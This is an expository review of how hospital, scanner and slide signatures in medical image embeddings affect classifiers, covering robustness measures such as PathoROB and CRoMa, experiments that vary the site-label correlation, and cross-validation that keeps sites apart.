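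The team also found that the hospital signature could cause diagnostic errors. In one example, a classifier that had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. The example does not show how often such errors would happen in practice.

Kömen and colleagues then tried two kinds of correction that leave the foundation model unchanged. One standardises the stain colours in the images, and the other adjusts the embeddings to remove differences between centres. The corrections considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that even using both kinds together did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres. Other teams have since raised the index by training the foundation models further, as in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves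 robustness and downstream performance*.

Much of what PathoROB measures as a hospital signature may come from the scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* clustered Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres without using any labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clusters' agreement with the centres was 0.46, and their agreement with the presence of cancer was 0.00. Patches from the three centres that had used the same model of scanner grouped together. The other two centres had each used a different scanner, and the patches from each formed a separate cluster.

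### A distance instead of a count

Grisi and colleagues object that the PathoROB index leaves out many patches. On the lymph-node images it uses only 11 neighbours for each patch, and these often all share the patch's tissue type and hospital. Such a patch adds nothing to *SO* or *OS*. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of the patches counted towards the score, so each model was in effect tested on a different set. The problem was much smaller on PathoROB's other datasets, where the index uses more neighbours.

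Their alternative, CRoMa, looks as far as necessary to find five neighbours of each informative kind. It compares the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same class from another hospital, $d_{SO}$, with the average distance to the five nearest patches with another class from the same hospital, $d_{OS}$:

$$\mathrm{CRoMa}=\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

Each patch gets its own value. If a patch's $d_{OS}$ is 0.30 and its $d_{SO}$ is 0.20, the value is 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A positive value means that patches with the same biology are closer to it than patches from the same hospital, and a negative value means the reverse.

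The table shows some of the results for the lymph-node images. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour probes. DINOv2-B is a general model trained on everyday photographs.

| Model | Accuracy for tumour or normal | Accuracy for centre | PathoROB index | Patches counted in the index | Median CRoMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 |
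| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% | −0.21 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 68.0% | 0.05 |

CONCH and Hibou-L separated tumour from normal tissue equally well but were at opposite ends of the CRoMa ranking. High accuracy on the biological task is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the hospital shapes the embeddings. Training on pathology images did not guarantee robustness either, since 11 of the 20 pathology models had a lower median CRoMa than DINOv2-B.

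The new measure changed the ranking of the models very little. Its rank correlation with the PathoROB index was 0.95 on these images, so the missing patches had not seriously distorted the earlier comparison. The accuracy of the centre probe predicted the ranking almost as well, with a correlation of −0.94, so this simple probe would have been nearly enough to rank the models.

CRoMa's main advantage is that it shows how results vary between patches for the same model. For GenBio-PathFM, 9.2% of patches had a value of zero or below, compared with 99.3% for Hibou-L. The average over the worst tenth of patches was negative for every model on all three PathoROB datasets in Grisi and colleagues' main comparison. A model with a good median can therefore still have a group of patches for which the hospital matters more than the tissue.

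### Recognising single slides

PANDA-PLUS-Bench tests whether embeddings reveal the individual slide rather than the hospital. Ebbert and Della Corte used 2,770 patches from nine prostate biopsies, each from a different patient and all from Radboud, a Dutch hospital. Probes of seven foundation models identified the slide with 81% to 90% accuracy, against 11% for guessing. The slides remained easy to recognise after the team removed all colour, so correcting stain colours would probably not prevent this.

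The team also trained classifiers to grade the tissue. Accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training and test patches came from the same slide, but 47% to 60% when the test slide was new. Some of this gap may be biological, because tissue from one patient's tumour tends to look alike.

Embeddings that revealed more about the slide did not consistently work worse on new slides. Slides were easiest to recognise from the embeddings of HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue (90.3%), but HistoEncoder also had the highest accuracy on new slides (59.7%). Slides were among the hardest to recognise from Virchow2's embeddings (81.0%), yet its accuracy on new slides was only 47.2%, the joint lowest. Ebbert and Della Corte conclude that encoding less about confounders is "necessary but insufficient" for good performance, but HistoEncoder's result suggests that it may not be necessary. The comparison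 was uneven, though, because HistoEncoder received larger patches than the other models. Nine slides are also too few to give much weight to small differences.

Slide signatures can also inflate the results of site probes. If patches from one slide appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can identify the hospital by recognising the slide. Researchers need to keep all patches from a slide, and preferably all slides from a patient, in the same set.

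### Encoded or used?

The main objection to these experiments is that a network can encode the site without using it. Foundation models learn to represent whatever distinguishes one image from another, including differences between hospitals' images.

Some results suggest that a network can perform well across sites even when its embeddings reveal the site. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* added a decoder that outlines brain structures to a frozen network whose embeddings clearly revealed the site, and trained the decoder on scans from two sites. On scans from other sites, its outlines had an overlap score of 0.84 with the reference outlines, where 1 is perfect. The reference outlines came from software designed to work across different scanners, so the score is not an absolute measure of accuracy. In pathology, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models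 on soft-tissue tumours with deliberately varied stains and scanners. Virchow was among the models that performed well despite this variation, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains, yet Grisi's probe could identify the centre from Virchow's embeddings with 94% accuracy.

De Jong and colleagues reply that information about the hospital is probably entangled with information about the disease, so a later step cannot cleanly remove it. The brain study found such entanglement. Deleting the directions that revealed the site, at all five stages of the network, reduced the overlap score from 0.84 to 0.18, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. This explains why information about the site is hard to remove, but it does not show that the decoder used the site as a shortcut.

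Methods that cannot ignore part of an embedding give better evidence. Image search, for example, returns the slides whose embeddings are closest to that of the query slide. Dehkharghanian and colleagues searched for the five closest matches to each of ten prostate cancer slides from the University of Pittsburgh. Of the 50 results, 43 also came from Pittsburgh, whereas the researchers had expected about 10.

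Nearest-neighbour classifiers have the same weakness. De Jong and colleagues examined patches of breast and colon cancer that such a classifier had confused. All five centres had supplied patches of both cancers, so if the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from that centre.

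The nearest-neighbour result may not apply to logistic regression, which can learn to ignore features. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches where the centre caused nearest-neighbour errors. This is only weak evidence that the result applies, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be difficult for both methods.

Glocker and colleagues showed more directly that a classifier can use the site. They trained random forests to predict a person's sex from brain scans that had been stretched to a standard size, which removes brain size as a clue. When the Cambridge study and UK Biobank both contained men and women in equal proportions, accuracy was 79.7%. When all the women came from the Cambridge study and all the men from UK Biobank, it rose to 99.0%. The extra accuracy must have come from differences between the studies, because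 the brains were no more informative about sex than before.

PathoROB includes a similar test for foundation models. Researchers train logistic regression on the embeddings several times, gradually strengthening the correlation between the centre and the biological class. The number of training patches from each class and each centre stays the same. The test patches are balanced, so using the centre cannot help. If accuracy falls as the correlation grows, the classifier has been relying on the centre.

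Grisi and colleagues ran this test on all 20 pathology models. They measured the share of above-chance accuracy each classifier lost, because PathoROB's own measure gives the same score to a fall from 60% to 50% in a two-class task as to a fall from 95% to 79.2%, although only the first leaves the classifier guessing. Models with a higher median CRoMa lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The PathoROB index predicted the losses about as well. The correlations for CRoMa were weaker at centres absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because unfamiliar images cause additional errors.

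Of these experiments, this one best answers the objection. It shows that ordinary classifiers use the site when it predicts the label, and that they tend to lose more accuracy when the site dominates the embeddings. A robustness score still cannot establish whether a particular hospital's classifier relies on the site, because that reliance also depends on how site and label are correlated in its training data.

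## Experiments that vary the link between site and label

PathoROB's test increases the correlation between site and label step by step. Other researchers have applied the same design to whole slides and to a newer kind of medical imaging. They too keep the number of training samples fixed, and usually the totals for each site and label as well. Some also test the classifiers on data in which the correlation is reversed.

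Keeping the number of images and the overall disease rate fixed rules out simpler explanations for a change in accuracy. If a researcher made disease rates differ between two hospitals by deleting healthy patients from one, the classifier would also have fewer training images, and the disease would become more common overall.

### Two measures of the link

The phi coefficient, φ, measures the link when there are two sites and two labels:

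$$\varphi=\frac{N_{1,\mathrm{d}}\,N_{2,\mathrm{h}}-N_{2,\mathrm{d}}\,N_{1,\mathrm{h}}}{\sqrt{N_1\,N_2\,N_{\mathrm{d}}\,N_{\mathrm{h}}}}$$

Here $N_{1,\mathrm{d}}$ is the number of diseased people at site 1, $N_{2,\mathrm{h}}$ is the number of healthy people at site 2, and so on. Symbols with one subscript are totals. φ is 0 when the disease is equally common at both sites, 1 when all the diseased people come from site 1 and all the healthy people from site 2, and −1 in the reverse case.

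Cramér's V works for any number of sites and labels. It compares the observed count *O* for each combination of site and label with *E*, the count one would expect if the two were unrelated:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M\,\min(|Y|-1,\,|H|-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

*M* is the number of samples, |*Y*| the number of labels and |*H*| the number of sites. V runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign.

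The table shows one of the training sets used in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026).

| | Healthy | Diseased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Device 2 | 12 | 36 | 48 |

For this table, φ is (12 × 12 − 36 × 36)/48², or −0.5. If device and disease were unrelated, each of the four cells would hold 24 people. Each actual count differs from that by 12, so χ² is 4 × 144/24 = 24, and V is the square root of 24/96, or 0.5. In a two-by-two table, V always equals the absolute value of φ. Someone who guessed whether each person had the disease from the device alone would be right 75% of the time.

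Correlations this strong occur in real data. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH chest X-rays, φ between hospital and pneumonia is about 0.49. But both measures can look small when a disease is rare. In the most unequal dataset that Zech and colleagues engineered, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, yet φ was only 0.22. This is because the much larger group without pneumonia was split almost evenly between the hospitals.

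V can also be well above zero by chance. With 200 slides from 24 hospitals, V between hospital and a binary label would typically be about 0.34 even if the two were unrelated.

### Four imaging devices of the same model

Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body. Tissue that absorbs the light warms and expands slightly, producing ultrasound that sensors on the skin record. Blood absorbs light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the images can show blood supply as well as anatomy. Bender and colleagues examined four devices of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo.

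They first held the probes of three devices over a water tank, where there was no tissue to vary. The devices differed in their laser energy at each wavelength, in the noise from their sensors, and in how strongly the membrane covering the probe showed up against the noise. Images of people's calves, taken with devices 1 and 2, revealed further differences:

- Four of device 1's 256 sensors were broken, which left streaks in its images.
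- On device 2, every eighth sensor registered the sound slightly too early, which left different streaks.
- Electromagnetic interference produced rings in device 1's images.
- The skin appeared about 1.6 mm deeper in device 2's images, possibly because the two probes held different amounts of the fluid that carries sound to the sensors.

The team wrote a correction for each of these faults. The corrections realigned the early sensors, replaced the broken sensors' signals with estimates from neighbouring sensors, filtered out interference and moved the skin to a standard depth. The team also averaged eight successive frames to reduce noise.

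To measure what remained, the team used the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (nHSIC). In the version used here, it is

$$\mathrm{nHSIC}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}z\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;z^{\top}z}$$

*X* has one row of features for each image and *z* lists the device used for each image, both with their averages subtracted. The subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The result is 0 if no feature rises or falls with the device, and 1 if all the variation between images follows the device.

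The corrections reduced nHSIC for the device from 0.440 to 0.189 but hardly changed it for health status, from 0.045 to 0.043, which suggests that they removed little information about the disease. By this measure, the corrected images were still more than four times as strongly associated with the device as with health status.

Networks trained to name the device from the corrected images reached an AUROC of 1.0 on 64 new people. This is compatible with the lower nHSIC, because a classifier needs only one consistent difference between devices, even if it contributes little to the overall variation. Networks could also identify the device from cropped images. Given a square of tissue 3 mm wide, about 1% of the original image, they reached an AUROC of 0.98 with all six wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

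The team then trained networks to recognise peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. The full dataset had 142 healthy people and 153 patients, spread so evenly between the two devices that φ was only about 0.05. The correlations in the experiment therefore came almost entirely from the team's choice of training samples. The team used nine levels of φ, each with 96 people, and averaged the predictions of five networks at each level. A negative φ means that most of the patients came from device 2.

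The table, based on results from Bender and colleagues, shows the AUROC for seven of the training levels.

| φ in training | Test φ = −1 | Test φ = −0.5 | Test φ = 0 | Test φ = 0.5 | Test φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| −0.25 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
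| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The classifiers trained at φ = −0.5 scored 0.82 on test data with the same correlation, and those trained without any correlation scored 0.76 on the same data. A developer who drew training and test data from the same source would therefore have preferred the biased classifiers. Those classifiers' score fell to 0.68 when device and disease were unrelated, and to 0.34, worse than guessing, when the correlation was completely reversed.

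With only 64 test subjects, the fall on the balanced test, taken alone, could be due to chance. The 95% intervals overlap, at 0.57 to 0.79 for the biased classifiers and 0.64 to 0.88 for the unbiased ones. The difference between 0.94 (0.85 to 1.00) and 0.34 (0.16 to 0.54) is far too large to be chance.

The team did not need a new test set for each column. It had 16 people for each combination of device and health status, and calculated what the score would be if the proportions were different. The calculation is equivalent to

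$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\varphi)=\frac{1-\varphi^2}{2}\,W+\frac{(1+\varphi)^2}{4}\,A_{12}+\frac{(1-\varphi)^2}{4}\,A_{21}$$

*W* is the probability that the classifier ranks a patient above a healthy person when both were on the same device, averaged over the two devices. *A*₁₂ is the same probability when the patient was on device 1 and the healthy person on device 2, and *A*₂₁ is the probability with the devices swapped.

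For the classifiers trained at φ = −0.5, *A*₂₁ is 0.94 and *A*₁₂ is 0.34. The published scores imply a *W* of about 0.72, not far below the 0.78 of the unbiased classifiers. The biased classifiers could therefore still recognise the disease fairly well among people on the same device, and erred mainly when comparing people on different devices.

The biased classifiers also tended to call people on device 2 diseased and people on device 1 healthy. Their specificity was 50 percentage points higher on device 1, and their sensitivity was 31 points higher on device 2, though the interval for the second gap just reaches zero. For the unbiased classifiers, the gaps were 7 and 13 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The gaps grew with the correlation in training. At φ = 1 and φ = −1, the classifiers assigned everyone on one device to the same category.

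Even in the unbiased networks, which were trained without a correlation between device and health, features in the early layers depended more on the device than on health. In the deeper layers, they depended more on health. The unbiased networks thus encoded a site signature without relying on it much. In networks trained at φ = −1, by contrast, dependence on the device increased towards the output.

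Devices 1 and 2 were different versions of the model, and device 2 had better shielding against interference from the laser, so two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart. Recognising the device was also much easier than recognising the disease. The networks could recognise the device perfectly, but their best AUROC for the disease on balanced data was only 0.77. Bender and colleagues expect a given correlation between device and disease to do less harm when the device is harder to recognise or the disease is easier to recognise.

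### Six pathology models on whole slides

To classify a whole slide, developers usually train an aggregator, a small network that combines the embeddings of the slide's patches into one prediction. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hospital signature in the patches affects the prediction for the slide.

The experiments used six foundation models and two aggregators, ABMIL and TransMIL. ABMIL takes a weighted average of the patch embeddings, while TransMIL first adjusts each embedding based on the others. The models were tested on four tasks: telling benign from malignant skin tumours, finding cancer in lymph nodes, distinguishing two types of breast cancer, and distinguishing two types of lung cancer. The slides for each task came from two centres.

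The team trained classifiers at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using the same number of slides each time. It drew ten random training sets at each level for each of five test groups, and always tested on slides for which centre and class were unrelated. It did not standardise the stain colours, in order to preserve the differences between centres.

To summarise the results, Carretero and colleagues introduced the area under the Cramér's V curve (AUCC). If $B_V$ is the balanced accuracy of classifiers trained at level *V*, then

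$$\mathrm{AUCC}=\frac14\left(\frac{B_0}{2}+B_{0.25}+B_{0.5}+B_{0.75}+\frac{B_1}{2}\right)$$

The score combines accuracy with robustness, so it can be hard to interpret. A classifier that does not use the centre at all and has 70% accuracy at every level has an AUCC of 70. So does one whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50%, which is chance, as it comes to rely entirely on the centre.

The table gives the scores with ABMIL for each task, and the averages for both aggregators.

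| Model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung | Average, ABMIL | Average, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

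Accuracy fell for all models and tasks as the correlation increased, so combining many patches does not cancel out the hospital signature. CONCH and KEEP were the least affected. On the breast cancer slides, they remained accurate even at high V, where most other combinations had become much less accurate.

Both of these models were trained on text as well as images, which Carretero and colleagues suggest makes embeddings depend less on the centre. Two models are not much evidence, especially as the six also differ in size and training data. KEEP had the lowest AUCC of all on lymph nodes with ABMIL, at 54.8, which could mean that it relied heavily on the centre or that it was never good at the task.

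The aggregator mattered too. ABMIL scored 1.18 points higher than TransMIL on average, and the difference was 13 points for CONCH on lymph nodes. A foundation model's robustness score therefore cannot fully predict how a classifier built on it will behave. In an earlier comparison, CONCH and Virchow2 had the same median CRoMa on lymph-node patches, but their AUCCs on lymph-node slides differed by almost 14 points with ABMIL.

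The team repeated the experiments after applying ComBat, a statistical correction that shifts and rescales the values from each centre to make them comparable. The AUCC got worse in 34 of the 48 combinations of model, aggregator and task and improved in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. The effect varied widely by task. ComBat helped in 9 of 12 combinations on lymph nodes, by up to 7.8 points, but in only one of 12 on breast cancer, where the largest loss was 8.5 points.

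At high V, ComBat may have removed differences between diagnoses along with those between centres. The published scores are not enough to confirm this, because each is an average over all levels of V. The explanation would be supported if ComBat lowered scores mainly at high V. Lower scores at V = 0 would suggest that ComBat had damaged useful information even when centre and diagnosis were uncorrelated.

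Some newer foundation models include a pretrained aggregator, which combines the patches into one embedding for the whole slide. Grisi and colleagues tested four of these models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, at 11 levels of V. Averaged over those levels, the classifiers lost between 6.5% (with MOOZY) and 24.5% (with Prov-GigaPath) of the above-chance accuracy they had at V = 0, so pretraining the aggregator did not solve the problem.

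On 324 biopsies from a third source, MOOZY's classifiers instead improved by 4.8% on the same measure. A stronger shortcut should not help at a new centre, so this result shows that other factors can affect accuracy there. Prov-GigaPath's classifiers had a balanced accuracy of only 54.8% on those biopsies at V = 0, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Balancing the test set after training

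Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and remove the correlation from the test set. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. Software that read the radiologists' reports labelled about 3% of the X-rays as showing a fracture.

Classifiers trained on image features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs could predict fracture and 19 other variables, all to some extent. Five of the 19 described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall). The other 14 described the hospital's procedures, such as the model of scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The AUROC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture.

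To find out what the fracture classifier relied on, Badgeley and colleagues built four test sets. Each contained all 207 test images with a fracture and about the same number without one, selected in a different way. For the matched sets, they calculated how much each pair of images differed across the chosen variables, then picked the closest available match for each fracture. After matching, the variables had little or no association with fracture, so a classifier could no longer gain much by recognising them.

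| How the team chose images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

After full matching, the classifier did no better than guessing, so it had apparently detected almost nothing of the fractures themselves. In support of this, a model given only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image features did not improve it.

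The results do not show how much the patient variables and the hospital variables each contributed. Doctors send patients with different symptoms to different departments, which have different scanners, so matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners. This may explain some of the fall from 0.76 to 0.67. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

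The same test can also suggest that a classifier does not rely on the matched variables. The team applied it to a hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and the AUROC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched sets. This test was less strict because fewer variables had been recorded for matching. But the Adelaide network also had better information about the bone. It cropped each X-ray to the hip joint before analyzing it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and it was trained on about twice as many images, with a higher share of fractures.

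The Mount Sinai classifier worked from images reduced to 299 × 299 pixels, each summarised in ten numbers. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so they may have kept little detail about fractures. The classifier's failure is therefore not evidence about hip-fracture networks in general.

### Cause and natural data

In the graded experiments, researchers set the correlation between site and label and kept the totals fixed. If classifiers trained at a higher correlation then do worse on the same balanced test, the higher correlation caused the drop, apart from any effect of chance differences in which samples the researchers drew. Repeating the draw, as Carretero and colleagues did, reduces that uncertainty.

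The experiments provide less evidence about which features the classifiers recognised. Nobody assigned patients to devices or hospitals at random, so a site signature may include differences between patients. Researchers can avoid this by creating an artificial signature, as Howard and colleagues did with a simulated stain, but an artificial signature may be easier or harder to recognise than a real one.

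Matching after training gives weaker evidence of cause because the training data never change. The matched images may also be harder to classify for other reasons, and unrecorded variables can remain unbalanced. The advantage of matching is that it tests a finished classifier trained on data with their natural correlations.

Neither Bender and colleagues nor Carretero and colleagues trained a classifier on more than two sites. With two sites, any feature that separates them is enough to exploit the correlation. In an archive with dozens of hospitals, the same V could come from one hospital that supplied only cancers or from small differences in cancer rates across all the hospitals, and one might be much easier for a network to exploit than the other. Bender and colleagues suggest that pooling data from many devices could make each device's signature less useful, provided there are enough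 samples and both patients and healthy people are evenly spread across the devices.

The training sets were also small. To reach V = 1 on the breast cancer slides, all the training examples of the rarer type had to come from one centre. The two centres had only 18 and 21 such slides, and the team needed some of them for testing. A network trained on so few examples of a disease may rely on the site when one trained on thousands would not. But the theory of Marty and colleagues predicts that more data can eventually strengthen reliance on a complicated site signature. Neither study varied the amount of training data, so their results don't show whether more data would weaken or strengthen reliance on the site.

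It is also unclear how strong a correlation has to be before it does harm. Bender and colleagues saw unequal errors between devices at φ = 0.25 and −0.25, but in their experiment the device was perfectly recognisable and the disease was hard to detect. For a rare disease, a φ below 0.25 can mean that nearly every case came from one hospital.

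## Cross-validation that keeps sites apart

Researchers who have no data from an outside hospital usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by cross-validation, which reuses one dataset for training and testing. If they split the data at random, the estimate includes any accuracy the classifier gains by recognising sites.

### Random folds

In k-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the samples at random into *k* equal parts, called folds. They train a model on all the folds but one, test it on the fold they left out, and repeat this for each fold. They average the *k* scores to estimate performance, then usually train a final model on all the data. In the stratified version, each fold has about the same share of positive cases as the whole dataset.

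Random folds put samples from every large site in both the training and test data. On the pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a model that predicts pneumonia only from the hospital has an AUROC of about 0.86. In five-fold cross-validation, each fold would contain about 31,000 of these images, with nearly the same mix of hospitals. Whichever fold was held out, the model would learn the two hospitals' pneumonia rates from the other four and score about 0.86.

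Such stable scores can make a result look more reliable than it is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that repeating the random split only gives a more precise answer to the wrong question. They advise researchers to decide first what will be new when the model is in use (a sample, a patient or a hospital) and to split the data by that unit. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* pointed out in 2012 that cross-validation overestimates performance when brain scans from one site fall on both sides of the split.

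Splitting data by patient does not keep sites apart. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined datasets for models that answer questions about tissue slides. In one of them, WSI-VQA, the training and test sets shared no patients, but every institution in the test set had also supplied training slides.

Zhang and colleagues also compared slide embeddings from the foundation model TITAN, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.23 for slides from different institutions, 0.74 for slides from different patients at the same institution and 0.90 for slides from the same patient. Some of the similarity within institutions probably reflects shared disease. The Cancer Genome Atlas gives an institution a separate code for each study it contributes to, so slides with the same code usually show the same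 type of cancer.

### Whole sites as folds

In leave-one-site-out cross-validation, each site in turn is the test set, and the model trains on all the others. A model that only sorts images by hospital gives every test image the same score, because they all come from one hospital, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Holding out one site at a time works badly for an archive with dozens of sites, because many sites have only a few patients or patients who all have the same label. Howard and colleagues proposed preserved-site cross-validation for such archives, which puts several whole sites in each fold so that no site is in both the training and the test data.

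Random folds of patients are still appropriate for testing how well a model works at the hospitals that supplied its training data, while holding out a hospital tests how well it works at a new one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat these as two separate questions and test for each.

Pooling scores from different sites can distort the AUROC, because leave-one-site-out cross-validation uses a different model to score each site, and the models may not use the same scale. *Cyst-X* (2025) tested classifiers of pancreatic cysts at seven centres. For one type of model, the pooled AUROC was 0.62. Recalibrating each model, without using data from the centre it was tested on, raised this to 0.78. Ordinary recalibration doesn't change the order of patients within a centre, so the gain probably came from putting the seven models on a common scale. Calculating the AUROC separately for each site and averaging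 the results avoids the problem.

### Assigning sites to folds

If researchers distribute whole sites among the folds at random, one fold may get most of the positive cases. Howard and colleagues therefore choose the assignment by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem whose objective contains squared terms. Let $n_{s,f}$ be the number of patients at site *s* with label *f*. Let $m_{s,c}$ be 1 if site *s* is in fold *c*, and 0 otherwise. The program is

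$$\min_{m}\ \sum_{c=1}^{k}\sum_{f}\left(\sum_{s}m_{s,c}\,n_{s,f}-\frac1k\sum_{s}n_{s,f}\right)^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{c=1}^{k}m_{s,c}=1\ \text{ for every site } s,\qquad m_{s,c}\in\{0,1\}$$

The first term in the brackets is the number of patients with label *f* in fold *c*, and the second is the number that fold would have if the label were spread evenly across folds. The constraints put each site in exactly one fold.

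Suppose six sites have the following patients, and there are three folds.

| Site | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 15 |
| D | 12 | 35 |
| E | 10 | 30 |
| F | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 150 |

Each fold should have 30 positives and 50 negatives. Pairing the sites in alphabetical order gives folds of similar size, with 75, 80 and 85 patients, but 60% of the first fold is positive, compared with 18% of the last. The first fold has 15 positives too many and 20 negatives too few, and the last has the opposite imbalance. The middle fold matches the target exactly, so the objective is 2 × (15² + 20²) = 1,250.

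The best assignment is A with F, B with E, and C with D. Every fold then has exactly 30 positives and 50 negatives, and the objective is 0, the lowest possible value. Six sites can be divided among three folds in only 122 ways, so a computer can try them all. With 30 sites there are about 34 trillion ways, so researchers need an optimisation program. Howard and colleagues used CPLEX, a commercial one.

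The software library scikit-learn offers a faster method that assigns sites to folds one at a time but doesn't guarantee the best result. The assignment depends on a random seed. *Ensemble Classification and Cancer-Specific Gene Signatures from Quality-Aware Hybrid Gene Selection* (2026) used this method to classify cancers by gene activity, and repeated the analysis with four more seeds to see how much the assignment mattered. It also selected genes separately within each training set, because selecting them using all the data would have let the test sites influence the model.

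Researchers also have to decide what counts as a site. In *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026), the development data from the Cancer Genome Atlas had 395 site codes but only 147 site names. Splitting folds by site code, as the gene study did, can therefore leave one hospital's samples in several folds.

### Howard's study of six cancers

Howard and colleagues studied more than 3,000 patients in the Cancer Genome Atlas with breast, colorectal, kidney, or head and neck cancer, or one of two types of lung cancer. Pathologists outlined the tumour on each slide, and software divided the outlined area into small square tiles. The team then took a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs and trained it further on the tiles.

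The team first trained networks to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide, deliberately putting slides from every hospital in every fold. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.96 for every cancer. A network given the patients' clinical details instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so the recorded differences between patients explain little of this success.

Adjusting the slides' colours to a common standard made the hospitals only slightly harder to recognise. The average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every method and cancer, and converting the images to greyscale caused the largest falls. In the breast cancer slides, measures of texture still differed more between hospitals than any simple measure of colour did.

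To compare the effects of staining and biology, the team ran a simulation with breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. A network had to pick out 23 target slides from a set of 69. The other 46 all came from tumours with oestrogen receptors, a feature that networks can usually detect in tissue. The team varied the share of target slides that came from tumours without these receptors and the share that had an artificial colour change of at most 5%.

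When every target slide had the colour change, the AUROC was 1.00, and no colour correction brought it below 0.934. Without the colour change, the network did better as more of the targets lacked receptors, but this pattern disappeared as the team altered more slides. Howard and colleagues concluded that networks recognise hospitals mainly by how each hospital processes its slides. The simulation shows that a faint colour change can outweigh a real biological difference, but it is weaker evidence about real hospitals because the team chose the size of the colour change and tested only one biological difference.

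**Predicting 58 features.** The team then trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, first with three random folds and then with three folds that kept hospitals apart. Keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. With random folds, the networks could predict 56 of the features better than chance. When hospitals were kept apart, the AUROC fell for 51 of these, and 20 could no longer be predicted better than chance. The table shows some of the features whose AUROC fell.

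| Feature | Cancer | Random folds | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Lung (squamous) | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion | Lung (adenocarcinoma) | 0.637 | 0.417 |
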